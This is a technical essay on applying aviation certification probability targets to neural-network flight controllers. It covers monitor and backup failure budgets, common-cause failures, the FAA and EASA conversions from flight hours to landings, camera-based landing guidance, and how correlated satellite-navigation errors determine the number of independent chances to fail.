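SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. While the committees were drafting it, Ganesh Pai, who later analysed the sign detector, asked a mailing list of safety engineers whether a trained model has failure modes and a failure rate. Pai explained in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (2023) that the standard was meant to give guidance on process that regulators could endorse. Its first issue was to cover only supervised learning in which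 training ends before the system enters service.

In a concept paper, EASA had accepted failure modes and failure rates as valid concepts for machine learning models. Pai thought this contradicted the agency's position that software has neither. He added that engineers were splitting into the same two camps over machine learning as they had over conventional software.

The case against assigning a network a failure rate is that the network, like other software, is deterministic, and that its failure probability changes with the operational profile. If a fault tree included such a rate, engineers might also multiply it by other numbers without showing that the causes are independent.

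Those who favour a failure rate can reply that a network's errors are often frequent enough to measure. A designer can use a measured rate, such as one misread image in a hundred, to work out how much protection the rest of the system must provide, which is not possible from an assurance level alone. Pai's later fault tree for the sign detector takes this approach.

Determinism is a weak objection to numerical failure targets for neural networks, since the randomness comes from the operational profile. A more serious objection is that very low error rates are hard to demonstrate. A developer can estimate an error rate of 10⁻² from a few thousand representative images, but a claimed rate of 10⁻⁹ is as hard to support for a network as for ordinary software. A numerical target is therefore most useful where the rest of the system can tolerate fairly frequent network failures.

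Regulators have moved slowly. The FAA favours an incremental approach within the existing safety system (*Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, 2024). EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025. In the meantime, the FAA recommends that manufacturers seek early agreement on their chosen method.

### A budget for a network with a monitor and a backup

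Suppose that a neural controller fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. A monitor watches it and, on detecting a failure, gives control to a simpler backup controller. The aeroplane is lost if the network fails and either the monitor misses the failure or the backup does not work. Let *m* be the probability of a miss and *b* the probability that the backup fails when called on. If the causes are independent, the limit of 10⁻⁹ requires

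10⁻⁴ × (*m* + *b*) ≤ 10⁻⁹, so *m* + *b* ≤ 10⁻⁵.

With a perfect backup, the monitor could miss at most one network failure in 100,000. If the monitor and the backup split that allowance equally, each can fail at most once in 200,000 network failures. Together they raise the network's permitted error rate by a factor of 100,000, from 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision on the strictest conversion for a 50 Hz controller.

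The backup is idle most of the time, so its failures may be hidden. If it fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and someone checks it every 100 hours, the probability that it is broken reaches 10⁻³ just before each check. That satisfies the 1/1,000 criterion but is 100 times the whole allowance for *m* + *b*. The FAA describes the same trade-off for pairs of failures, in which a hidden failure with a probability of 1/1,000 limits the other failure to about 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the network fails 100 times as often as that, the backup would need a check at least once an hour, which in practice means a continuous self-test.

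False alarms also use up the allowance. If the monitor raises them as often as the network fails, the backup has to take over twice as often, and *b* must be half as large to keep the same risk. At 50 Hz, a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision if the alarms are independent. A more sensitive monitor misses fewer failures but usually raises more false alarms.

Even a successful handover to the backup may be a failure condition. If it significantly increases the crew's workload, it is classified as major, and its limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour. A network that fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour would exceed this limit even if the monitor and the backup worked perfectly, so the design is acceptable only if a handover is no worse than minor.

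### Causes that the network and the monitor share

The budget assumed that the monitor is equally likely to miss any network failure. But some conditions may disable both. Let *c* be the share of network failures whose cause also blinds the monitor, and let *m* now be the probability that it misses any other failure. With a perfect backup, the catastrophic rate is

10⁻⁴ × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*] per hour.

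| Share of network failures that blind the monitor | Rate per hour if it misses 1 in 1,000 of the others | Rate per hour if it misses 1 in 100,000 of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1 percent | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 percent | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 percent | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

If the network and the monitor have no shared causes of failure, making the monitor 100 times better at detecting failures reduces the risk 100-fold. If 1 percent of network failures also stop the monitor from detecting them, the same improvement reduces the risk by only about 9 percent. Even a monitor that caught all the other failures would leave a rate of undetected failures of 10⁻⁶ per hour, 1,000 times the limit.

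The brake system contains a shared cause of this kind. The monitor in each computer checks the brake commands by recalculating them from the same pedal signals. If both pedal sensors stop sending data, the computer and its monitor both process this as no braking request from the pilot. The mechanical brakes would still work, but the system would not switch to them because the two results match. A monitor that used the same camera as a neural controller would have the same weakness.

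Using a second, separately developed network as the monitor would not guarantee independent failures either. Knight and Leveson tested this on conventional software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without working together, and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict, and eight failed together in two cases. The programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

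Neural networks may also fail together because their developers often use similar training data and methods. Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared the answers of several hundred language models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The correlation was high among the more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Language models are very different from flight controllers, so the 60 percent figure should not go into an aircraft's fault tree. But the finding makes it hard to assume that two networks will fail independently just because different teams trained them.

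A monitor that uses satellite navigation and a radio altimeter to compare the aeroplane's position with the runway's known location would share fewer causes of failure with a camera-based network. The manufacturer would still have to look for the remaining shared causes, such as a wrong runway position in a database that both systems use. For the budget above to hold, shared causes together could account for no more than one network failure in 100,000, even if the monitor caught every other failure and the backup never failed.

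## Automatic landing and the conversion from flight hours to landings

A landing is a convenient episode for a safety target, because almost every flight has exactly one. In the 1960s the British authority asked that an automatic landing system cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. Landings flown by pilots then had a fatal accident rate of roughly one in a million, so the automatic system had to be about ten times safer.

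The British figure covered everything in the system that could cause a fatal accident, whereas the modern limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. If a landing system has five such conditions and each is allowed to occur once in a billion landings, the modern total is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per landing, 20 times stricter than the British figure. This example treats the modern limit as a rate per landing, but it is a rate per flight hour, and American and European regulators appear to differ on how to convert it.

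### Limits on where the aeroplane touches down

Automatic landings vary even when nothing is broken, because of wind, turbulence and errors in the radio beam that guides the aeroplane. The rules for low-visibility landing limit this variation separately. The European specifications (CS-AWO) and the American circular AC 120-28D allow the aeroplane to touch down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway in no more than about one landing in a million. The same limit applies to landing with an outer wheel more than 21 metres from the centreline. On a runway 45 metres wide, a wheel at that distance is 1.5 metres from the edge.

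The allowed probability can be 10⁻⁶ rather than 10⁻⁹ because a touchdown slightly outside these limits may do no harm. If one in a thousand touchdowns outside the limits ended in catastrophe, the catastrophic rate would be 10⁻⁹ per landing.

Manufacturers estimate these probabilities by simulating many landings with randomly drawn winds, turbulence, beam errors and aircraft weights, and they check the simulator against flight tests. Suppose the outer wheels are 5 metres from the middle of the aeroplane, so the middle can be at most 16 metres from the runway centreline. If the sideways deviations follow a normal distribution centred on that line, a 10⁻⁶ probability of exceeding this limit corresponds to 4.9 standard deviations, so the standard deviation can be at most 3.3 metres. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, it could be at most 2.6 metres.

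On this assumption, a target 1,000 times stricter requires a spread only 20 percent smaller. The assumption is reasonable for a conventional autopilot that responds to gusts roughly in proportion to their strength. It is risky for a neural controller, which might land within a metre of the centreline on every ordinary runway but steer off an unusual one. The standard deviation would be small and would not reveal this failure.

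### The four-step calculation

For failure conditions in general, the FAA describes a four-step calculation that treats an aeroplane's life as a series of identical average flights.

1. Determine the average flight. Its duration *T* is the expected total flight hours divided by the expected number of flights, and the manufacturer also estimates the length of each phase, such as climb, cruise and landing.
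2. Calculate the probability of the failure condition on one such flight. For a single part that works at the start and has a failure rate λ(*t*), this probability is 1 − exp(−∫λ(*t*) d*t*), with the integral taken over the flight. The rate can be zero in some phases. If nobody knows whether the part works at the start, the calculation includes the probability that it has already failed.
3. Average the probability over a series of flights, because a hidden failure can persist from one flight to the next.
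4. Divide the average by *T*.

Suppose that the controller in the running example fails dangerously on one landing in 100,000, that a perfect monitor then switches to a backup, and that the backup fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The average flight lasts two hours. Mechanics check the backup every 15 flights, and its failures stay hidden in between. The probability that it is broken is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ by the end of the first flight after a check and 3 × 10⁻⁴ by the end of the fifteenth, with an average of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. If the causes are independent, the average probability of catastrophe is

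10⁻⁵ × 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ per landing.

This failure condition can arise only on landing, so the FAA's exception to the fourth step applies and the divisor is one hour. The result is 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is over the limit but within the tolerance of a factor of three. Dividing by two hours would give 0.8 × 10⁻⁹, which is within the limit.

For the third step, MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, by an author who helped to update the industry's guide to safety assessment, points out that the FAA's published formula for hidden failures makes no mathematical sense. According to the accompanying text, the average is the sum of the probabilities for all the flights divided by the number of flights. The formula instead divides the probability for one unspecified flight by the number of flights. For the backup above, using the fifteenth flight would give 3 × 10⁻⁴ / 15 = 2 × 10⁻⁵,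 an eighth of the true average. The criticism is correct, and the safe course is to follow the text.

Assuming that all flights have the average length can also cause errors. If a catastrophe requires two parts to fail on the same flight, its probability grows with the square of the flight time. A fleet that flies equal numbers of one-hour and three-hour flights averages two hours per flight, but the average of its squared flight times is 5 instead of 4, so the simplified calculation underestimates the risk by 20 percent. The FAA asks for a better model when the difference is significant. The probability that a network misjudges a landing does not normally depend on how long the flight was, so this correction would rarely matter for a landing controller without a backup.

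### Dividing by one hour or by the average flight

The FAA makes the exception so that a risk confined to one phase meets the limit in that phase, instead of being averaged over a long flight. An aeroplane on eight-hour flights lands once every eight flight hours. Dividing its risk per landing by eight would let its landing system fail eight times as often per landing as that of an aeroplane on one-hour flights.

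European guidance apparently has no such exception. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of its specifications for large aeroplanes, states the limits as average probabilities per flight hour, with the same figures as the FAA's. According to MathPages, EASA's method always divides by the average flight duration. The method follows a draft that experts from industry and the regulators completed in 2002, after deciding to drop the exception. The FAA restored the exception in its 2022 proposal and kept it in 2024 despite objections.

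MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* explains the objection with an example. A system is dangerous only during the first half hour of each flight, when its rate of catastrophic failure is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁸ per flight. If flights last ten hours, dividing by the duration gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the limit. Ten million flight hours then include a million flights, and the chance of a catastrophe is about 1 in 100. If flights last two hours, the same system averages 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and exceeds the limit. Ten million flight hours then include five million flights, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 5 in 100.

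Dividing by the average flight duration *T* therefore makes the figures for aircraft with short and long flights comparable. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* relates this to fatalities per passenger-mile. If a catastrophe kills everyone on board, the number of passengers cancels out, and the fatality rate is *c* / (*V* × *T*), where *c* is the probability of catastrophe per flight and *V* is the aeroplane's speed. Large airliners cruise at roughly the same speed, so a limit on *c* / *T* is in effect a limit on deaths per passenger-mile. At 500 miles per hour, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is one catastrophe in 500 billion miles.

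The table compares the two rules for a failure condition that can occur only on landing. The last two columns assume the system is exactly at the limit.

| Average flight | Limit per landing, dividing by flight duration | Limit per landing, dividing by one hour | Expected catastrophes in 10 million hours, dividing by duration | Expected catastrophes in 10 million hours, dividing by one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
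| 0.5 hours | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 hours | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 8 hours | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.00125 |

MathPages is right that the timing of a risk within a flight doesn't change the probability of catastrophe on that flight, but this doesn't settle which rule is better. Dividing by the flight's duration gives every aeroplane the same risk per hour, while dividing by one hour equalises the risk per landing. A passenger who wants each landing to be equally safe would prefer the FAA's rule.

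The history of the limit supports MathPages, because the original allowance of 10⁻⁷ for all system failures together was a rate per flight hour. If an aeroplane makes half-hour flights and its 100 catastrophic failure conditions can all occur only on landing, their combined rate under the FAA's exception could reach 2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, twice the intended total.

The exception also makes the definition of a failure condition more important. On eight-hour flights, a loss of pitch control that can happen at any time has an allowance of 8 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, while one that can happen only on landing has an allowance of 10⁻⁹. On half-hour flights, the landing-only condition has twice the allowance of the one that can happen at any time.

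For two-hour flights, using the union bound to divide each limit among the 1,000 decisions of the running example gives 2 × 10⁻¹² per decision under the European method and 10⁻¹² under the FAA's exception. A manufacturer that wants both American and European approval can use the lower limit, which comes from the FAA's exception when flights average more than an hour and from the European method when they average less. The manufacturer could also propose the European method to the FAA.

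### Which conditions to treat as certain

Manufacturers are not always allowed to treat bad weather as rare. The FAA usually requires them to assign a probability of 1 to very low visibility, including Category III weather, in which pilots may see little of the runway before touchdown. For some other conditions, the FAA publishes probabilities that manufacturers can use without further justification. Several of these conditions have two values, one from the low-visibility landing rules and one from research by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

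| Condition | Accepted probability |
|---|---|
| Category III weather | 1 |
| Weight and centre of gravity | 1, uniform over the approved range |
| Crosswind above 20 knots at take-off or landing | 10⁻² or 3 × 10⁻³ per flight |
| Headwind above 25 knots at take-off or landing | 10⁻² or 5 × 10⁻³ per flight |
| Tailwind above 10 knots at take-off or landing | 10⁻² or 3 × 10⁻³ per flight |
| Go-around (an abandoned landing) | 7 × 10⁻⁴ per flight |

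The difference between a certain condition and a rare one can decide whether a controller is acceptable. Suppose that a controller fails on 5 × 10⁻⁸ of landings in strong crosswinds and on 10⁻¹⁰ of all others. With a crosswind probability of 10⁻², its average is

0.01 × 5 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.99 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per landing,

which meets either limit for the running example. Now suppose that the higher failure rate occurs in Category III weather instead, and that such weather also affects one landing in a hundred. The average over real landings is the same, but the manufacturer has to assume that every landing takes place in Category III weather. The figure to compare with the limit is then 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is at least 25 times too high.

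A developer should therefore draw the test landings differently for the two kinds of condition. Winds can follow their natural frequencies. To learn more about strong crosswinds, the developer can put them in half of the simulated landings, as long as those landings count for only 1 percent of the result. For low visibility, the developer needs a separate set of landings, all in low visibility, and the controller has to meet the target on that set alone.

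Testing a camera-based network only in the lowest visibility would not be enough. The landing controller described earlier fails in low sun on a wet runway, and tests in fog would miss this failure because fog hides the sun. The FAA's tables have no entry for low sun, so a manufacturer would have to justify its own figure.

The FAA also warns manufacturers to check that a weather condition and a system failure are independent before multiplying their probabilities. A hydraulic pump is probably no more likely to break in a crosswind, but a neural network may be more likely to fail, because the aeroplane often approaches with its nose pointed partly into the wind and the runway then appears to one side of the camera image. Suppose a network fails on one landing in a million, always in a strong crosswind, and strong crosswinds occur on one landing in 100. Multiplying 10⁻⁶ by 10⁻² would give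 10⁻⁸, which is 100 times too low. The correct calculation multiplies the crosswind probability of 10⁻² by the failure rate in strong crosswinds, which is 10⁻⁴, and gives 10⁻⁶.

### Average risk and specific risk

Suppose a network always fails on one runway and never fails elsewhere. If one landing in 10,000 is on that runway, the network's average failure rate is 10⁻⁴ per landing, but its failure rate on that runway is 1. Safety engineers call the risk on a particular flight, or in a particular state of the aeroplane, the specific risk.

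The failure rate of the network in this example is far above any catastrophic limit, but even when a network meets a limit on the average, its failure rate can vary widely between runways. If all the failures happened on that one runway, a network could fail on one landing in 100,000 there and still average 10⁻⁹ per landing. Passengers who regularly used that airport would face 10,000 times the average risk.

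The measured failure rate also depends on how the developer chooses test runways. If the operator uses 500 runways and the developer simulates the same number of landings on each, the network that always fails on one of them will fail in 1 test out of 500, which is 20 times its average failure rate in service. If the developer draws 10,000 landings in proportion to traffic, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them uses the bad runway and the tests show no failures. Testing every runway and then weighting the results by traffic gives the right average and also reveals the specific risk.

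Once the developer knows about the bad runway, the operator can simply prohibit automatic landings there. The same failure rate would be harder to reduce if it came from an unrecognised combination of light, rain and runway markings.

Some rules limit specific risk. *Specific risk and standardised criteria for conducting aeroplane-level safety assessments* records the comments EASA received when it consulted on the subject in 2014. EASA's current guidance covers catastrophic failure conditions that need two failures, one of which can stay hidden for more than one flight. Once the hidden failure has occurred, the probability of the catastrophe must be on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. In the four-step example, a landing with a broken backup has a catastrophe risk of 10⁻⁵, which is about as high as this rule permits and several thousand times the average for all landings.

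The low-visibility landing rules in CS-AWO limit the risk in adverse conditions as well as the average risk. The probability of a touchdown outside the limits may be no more than 10⁻⁶ when all the variables follow their expected distributions. The manufacturer must also hold each variable at its most adverse value in turn while the others vary, and the probability may then be no more than 10⁻⁵. If the choice of runway counted as one of these variables, the network with the bad runway would fail this test. A similar test would suit neural controllers, because their failures may be concentrated in a few conditions, but it would cover only the variables that the developer had thought to include.

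### Errors per frame in neural landing guidance

Regulators have studied neural landing guidance with Daedalean, a Swiss company. According to Cima and colleagues, EASA and Daedalean used a visual landing system in their first joint report, from 2020, to work out how a neural network could fit into a safety assessment. They started from generalisation guarantees, which are statistical limits on a network's error on new data, and added input monitoring and output filtering. The guarantees hold only if the data met in service follow the same distribution as the development data, which is one reason for monitoring the inputs.

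The FAA then ran its own project with the company. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that guides a small aeroplane using only camera images. A network estimates the outline of the runway in each image, and conventional software calculates the aeroplane's position from it. A Kalman filter combines successive estimates to reduce noise. In March 2021 the team tested the system in Florida on 18 approaches and reported that it performed well.

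The consequences of an error depend on whether a pilot can take over. When the system only advises a pilot in daylight and good visibility, Balduzzi and colleagues classify a loss of guidance as minor, because the pilot can see the runway and land. Under the FAA's table for large aeroplanes, a minor failure condition may occur about once in 1,000 hours. If the same network landed the aeroplane with nobody able to take over, undetected wrong guidance could be catastrophic, and the limit would be a million times stricter. Eighteen approaches are too few to show that the network meets even the looser limit.

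Balduzzi and colleagues do not set the system's targets as error rates per frame. They use several other units:

- the number of false runway detections per flight hour, counted during the landing phase
- the probability of failing to detect a visible runway for more than a set number of seconds
- the share of time for which the system keeps track of a runway after finding it
- the probability that the system still marks its guidance as valid when the error exceeds a set value.

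Rates per hour of the landing phase and rates per flight hour need different conversions. If an approach lasts three minutes, one hour of the landing phase contains 20 approaches, so a rate of 10⁻³ false detections per hour is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. If someone mistook this for a rate per flight hour and the aeroplane's flights lasted two hours, they would get 2 × 10⁻³ per approach, which is 40 times too high.

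The target for undetected runways depends on how missed frames are distributed across approaches. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second, so a three-minute approach has 1,800 frames, and the network misses the runway in 1 percent of all frames. It might miss 18 scattered frames on each of 100 approaches, in which case the tracking software could bridge the gaps and no approach would fail. With the same error rate per frame, it might instead detect the runway in every frame of 99 approaches and never detect it on the other, which is a failure rate of 1 in 100 approaches.

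A generalisation guarantee for the average error per frame is therefore not enough to establish a failure rate per landing. The developer also has to know how long errors last, which Balduzzi and colleagues measured for their network as the autocorrelation time of its errors.

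## Satellite navigation and the number of independent chances to fail

A satellite navigation receiver poses the same problem as a neural controller. It typically produces one position a second, its errors persist from one position to the next, and its safety target covers a whole hour or a whole approach. To turn that target into a limit for a single position, engineers had to work out how many independent chances to fail there are in an hour.

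### Integrity risk and its exposures

A large position error is most dangerous when nobody knows about it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, therefore limits the integrity risk, which is the probability that the position error exceeds a set distance (the alert limit) and the system gives no warning within a set time (the time-to-alert). *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues, 2022) defines this risk so that only an error lasting the whole time-to-alert counts.

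The receiver cannot measure its own error without knowing the true position, so it calculates a protection level, which is a distance that the error should almost never exceed. The pilot can use the receiver for an operation only while the protection level is below the alert limit.

ICAO's limits have different exposures:

| Operation | Permitted integrity risk | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| En route flight | 10⁻⁷ | One hour |
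| Approach with vertical guidance | 10⁻⁷ for the vertical error | 150 seconds |
| Category III landing | 10⁻⁹ | One landing |

The hourly figure comes from *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026), and the approach figure from *A simple and robust K-factor computation method for GNSS integrity needs* (Mimouni, Maliet and Antic, 2023). The two figures are equal but cover different lengths of time. Twenty-four approaches of 150 seconds fit in an hour, so a receiver that used its full allowance on each would have an hourly risk of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶.

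The landing figure appears in the *GBAS CAT III L1 Safety Assessment Report*, which covers landings guided by satellites and a ground station at the airport. Its fault tree requires each cause of wrong guidance to meet 10⁻⁹ separately, without adding their probabilities, on the grounds that the causes are independent. This reasoning is doubtful, because three independent causes at 10⁻⁹ each still total almost exactly 3 × 10⁻⁹.

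ICAO's general limits also leave out the receiver's own failures. The rules of the Philippine aviation authority, CAAP (2023), apply these limits to a hypothetical "fault-free" receiver and add requirements for Category III. If a neural controller steers by satellite positions, its manufacturer has to fit wrong signals, receiver failures and the network's own mistakes within the 10⁻⁹ budget.

### Why successive positions are not separate chances

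Satellite signals slow down in the upper atmosphere, and the delay changes over minutes. If the delay makes the calculated position 20 metres too high, the position calculated a second later will also be about 20 metres too high, so the second calculation is hardly an independent chance to fail.

The correlation time measures how long an error persists. It is commonly defined as the delay after which the correlation between the error and its earlier value has fallen to 1/e, or about 0.37. In the simplest model, a first-order Gauss–Markov process, the correlation after a delay *t* is exp(−*t*/τ), where τ is the correlation time.

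Let *p* be the probability that a single position is dangerously wrong without a warning, *N* the number of positions in the exposure, and *P* the probability that at least one of them is. Then

*p* ≤ *P* ≤ *N* × *p*.

*P* equals *p* if the positions are always either all wrong or all right, and the right-hand side is the union bound. The effective number of independent samples is *N*ₑ = *P* / *p*, and the limit for a single position is the target for the whole exposure divided by *N*ₑ.

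*Evaluating Integrity and Continuity Over Time in Advanced RAIM* (Milner, Pervan and colleagues, 2020) developed this conversion for advanced receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (ARAIM). A receiver with ARAIM calculates its position from all the satellites in view, then again with some of them left out. If the positions differ by too much, it treats one of the signals as suspect.

Blanch and colleagues derived an upper bound on *N*ₑ that holds for any correlation. A dangerous error lasts at least as long as the time-to-alert, so checks spaced that far apart would detect every one. A 150-second approach with a time-to-alert of 6 seconds needs 25 checks, so *N*ₑ is at most 25. For an hour of en route flight, with a time-to-alert of 8 to 10 seconds, the bound is 360 to 450.

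They also point out that the risk is not proportional to the length of the exposure. If faults begin at a rate *R* and last for an average time *D*, the probability that a fault affects some part of an exposure of length *T* is

*R* × (*D* + *T*).

The term *R* × *D* is the probability that a fault is already present at the start. *Implementation of the Reference Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (She, Misovec and colleagues, 2023) uses a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and an average duration of one hour for a fault in a GPS satellite. The probability that a fault is present at the start or begins later is then 2 × 10⁻⁵ for an hour and 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ for a 150-second approach. The approach is 24 times shorter than the hour but has more than half the risk.

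### The dispute over how many chances there are

Engineers have used several values for the same exposures:

| Assumption | Chances in a 150-second approach | Chances in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The error stays constant throughout | 1 | 1 |
| The error stays constant for 360 seconds, then changes completely | 1 | 10 |
| One chance per time-to-alert | 25 | 360 to 450 |

Much of the early work on ARAIM assumed a single independent chance to fail. According to *Impact Analysis of Satellite Geometry Variation on ARAIM Integrity Risk* (2024), the rationale was that the correlation time is much longer than the exposure. The 360-second assumption comes from the standard for receivers that use satellite-based corrections. Mimouni and colleagues trace it to the time scale of corrections for the upper atmosphere and say that the model is acknowledged in the standard to be somewhat arbitrary. They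 show that, for an approach, the 360-second assumption is the most optimistic one possible.

A formula that they quote for the Gauss–Markov model supports this criticism. When the error has one dimension and the limit is *K* standard deviations from zero, with *K* large, the formula amounts to

*N*ₑ ≈ 1 + (*K*² − 1) × *T* / τ.

With a correlation time of 360 seconds, an approach of 150 seconds and *K* = 5.8, this gives about 15 chances. There are this many, even though the approach lasts less than half the correlation time, because an error already close to the limit needs only a small fluctuation to cross it, and the Gauss–Markov model has many small, fast fluctuations.

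*ARAIM Temporal Correlation Effect on PHMI* reports a case study with more than 1,700 effective samples. This is higher than the bound of 450, possibly because it includes errors that last less than the time-to-alert.

For satellite navigation, the choice matters less than these differences suggest. The receiver sets its protection level by multiplying the estimated standard deviation of the error by a factor *K*. Mimouni and colleagues calculate that *K* is 5.33 for one chance per approach and 5.88 for 25 independent chances. With 25 chances, the risk allowed for each position is 25 times smaller, but the protection level is only 10 percent larger because the tail of a Gaussian distribution falls steeply. In the simulations of *Integrity Risk Under Temporal Correlation for Horizontal ARAIM*, accounting for the extra chances reduced service availability by at most about 1 percent.

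Mimouni and colleagues therefore recommend treating the errors as independent. They prove that this is safe for Gaussian errors, because a Gaussian error with a given standard deviation is most likely to exceed the limit at some point during the exposure when its successive values are independent. For other distributions they use the union bound, which gives almost the same *K*. But real position errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so someone still has to show that the assumed distribution covers the true one down to a probability of 10⁻⁷ / 25, or 4 × 10⁻⁹.

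### How often a smooth error crosses a limit

For an error that changes smoothly, there is an exact way to count the chances. Stephen Rice, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a formula in the 1940s for how often a random signal rises through a given level. Let *x*(*t*) be a Gaussian error with an average of zero, whose statistics do not change over time. Then the average number of upward crossings per second is

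ν = (1 / 2π) × (σᵥ / σ) × exp(−*L*² / 2σ²),

where

- *L* is the limit
- σ is the standard deviation of the error
- σᵥ is the standard deviation of the error's rate of change.

The ratio σᵥ / σ shows how quickly the error fluctuates, and the exponential shows how rarely it gets as far as the limit.

If the error exceeds the limit during an exposure *T*, either it was above the limit at the start or it crossed the limit later. The probability *P* of an exceedance is therefore at most *p* + ν*T*, where *p* is now the probability that the error is above the limit at a given moment. The average time that the error spends above the limit on each occasion is *D* = *p* / ν, so the bound becomes

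*P* ≤ *p* × (1 + *T* / *D*).

This has the same form as the result for satellite faults, because the probability *p* that a fault is present at a given moment is *R* × *D*. For rare failures the bound is close to the true value, so the number of chances in an hour is about one plus the hour divided by the average duration of a failure. The correlation time affects this number only by helping to determine that duration.

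### The running example for an hour

Suppose that the 50 Hz controller flies the aeroplane for an hour with a target of 10⁻⁹, and that its errors have a correlation time of 10 seconds. The simplest conversion divides the hour into 360 blocks of 10 seconds and treats each block as one chance. The allowance is then

10⁻⁹ / 360 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹² per chance.

This is 500 times the 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ that remains if each decision has its own share. But a correlation time of 10 seconds is also consistent with other numbers of independent chances to fail. The table is based on the assumptions that the aeroplane is in danger as soon as the error exceeds a limit on one side, and that a perfectly safe controller would have zero error.

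| How the error behaves | Chances in an hour | Allowance per chance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant for the whole hour | 1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Constant for 10 seconds, then independent | 360 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Smooth Gaussian error, correlation time 10 seconds | About 1,500 | 6.8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Gauss–Markov error, correlation time 10 seconds | About 20,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Every decision treated separately | 180,000 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

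The third row uses Rice's formula with a correlation of exp(−(*t*/τ)²). To meet the hourly target, the limit has to be about 7.1 standard deviations from zero. The error then stays above the limit for only about 2.5 seconds at a time, much less than the correlation time. Rice's formula doesn't work for the Gauss–Markov error, which is too jagged to have a defined rate of change, so the fourth row uses the formula for that model. A 50 Hz computer would miss some of the briefest crossings, which would lower the count a little.

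The second and fourth rows have the same correlation time, but the allowance in the second is more than 50 times the allowance in the fourth. The figure of 360 is therefore a rough estimate and can be too generous.

If the controller's error were Gaussian, the developer could use the strictest row. The limit would have to be 6.9 standard deviations from zero for 360 chances and 7.7 for 180,000, so the error would have to shrink by only about 11 percent. But, as with touchdown points, a neural network's rare failures need not come from the tail of its ordinary errors. Reducing those errors by 11 percent would not stop the landing controller described earlier from failing in low sun.

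### Where the comparison with satellites breaks down

The correlation of ordinary errors can be a poor guide to how long failures last. Most of a controller's small deviations may come from gusts and disappear within 10 seconds. Suppose, however, that the controller fails only when the sun is within a particular 5-degree range of directions. The sun moves across the sky at about 15 degrees an hour, so on a steady heading the failure could last 20 minutes. An hour would then contain about 1 + 60/20 = 4 chances, and the allowance per chance would be 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Using 360 chances, based on the 10-second deviations, would be safe here but would make the requirement 90 times stricter than necessary.

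Brief failures cause the opposite problem. A slight change in input can sharply change a network's output, and a network that chooses between separate commands, such as "continue" and "go around", can switch on an arbitrarily small change. Suppose each decision has an independent 2.8 × 10⁻¹² probability of producing a wrong output. With 180,000 decisions an hour, the hourly probability of a wrong output is 5 × 10⁻⁷. If every wrong output were fatal, the controller would exceed its target by a factor of 500, even though it met the allowance for 360 chances.

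A little fast noise can greatly distort a value of *K* calculated from the correlation. Mimouni and colleagues started with a Gauss–Markov error whose correlation time was 360 seconds, then replaced 5 percent of its variance with noise that was independent from one output to the next. One published method for calculating *K* from the correlation gave 5.80 for the original error and 9.86 for the mixture. Treating all the outputs as independent gave 5.88 in both cases.

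The bound based on the time-to-alert could be useful for controllers, because a single wrong command usually does little harm. If the developer can show that wrong commands endanger the aeroplane only when they continue for at least two seconds, an hour contains at most 1,800 chances to fail, whatever the correlation between errors, and the allowance for each is 5.6 × 10⁻¹³. But the argument fails if interrupted errors are also dangerous. A controller that gave wrong commands for 1.9 seconds, then a correct one, then more wrong ones could steer the aeroplane off the runway without ever being wrong for two seconds in a row.

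The risk can also change during the hour. *Impact Analysis of Satellite Geometry Variation on ARAIM Integrity Risk* criticises the usual method, which multiplies the risk at one moment by the number of chances to fail, for assuming that the same satellites stay in view throughout. In its simulations, losing a single satellite increased the area where ARAIM failed its requirement from about 13 percent of the globe to 67 percent.

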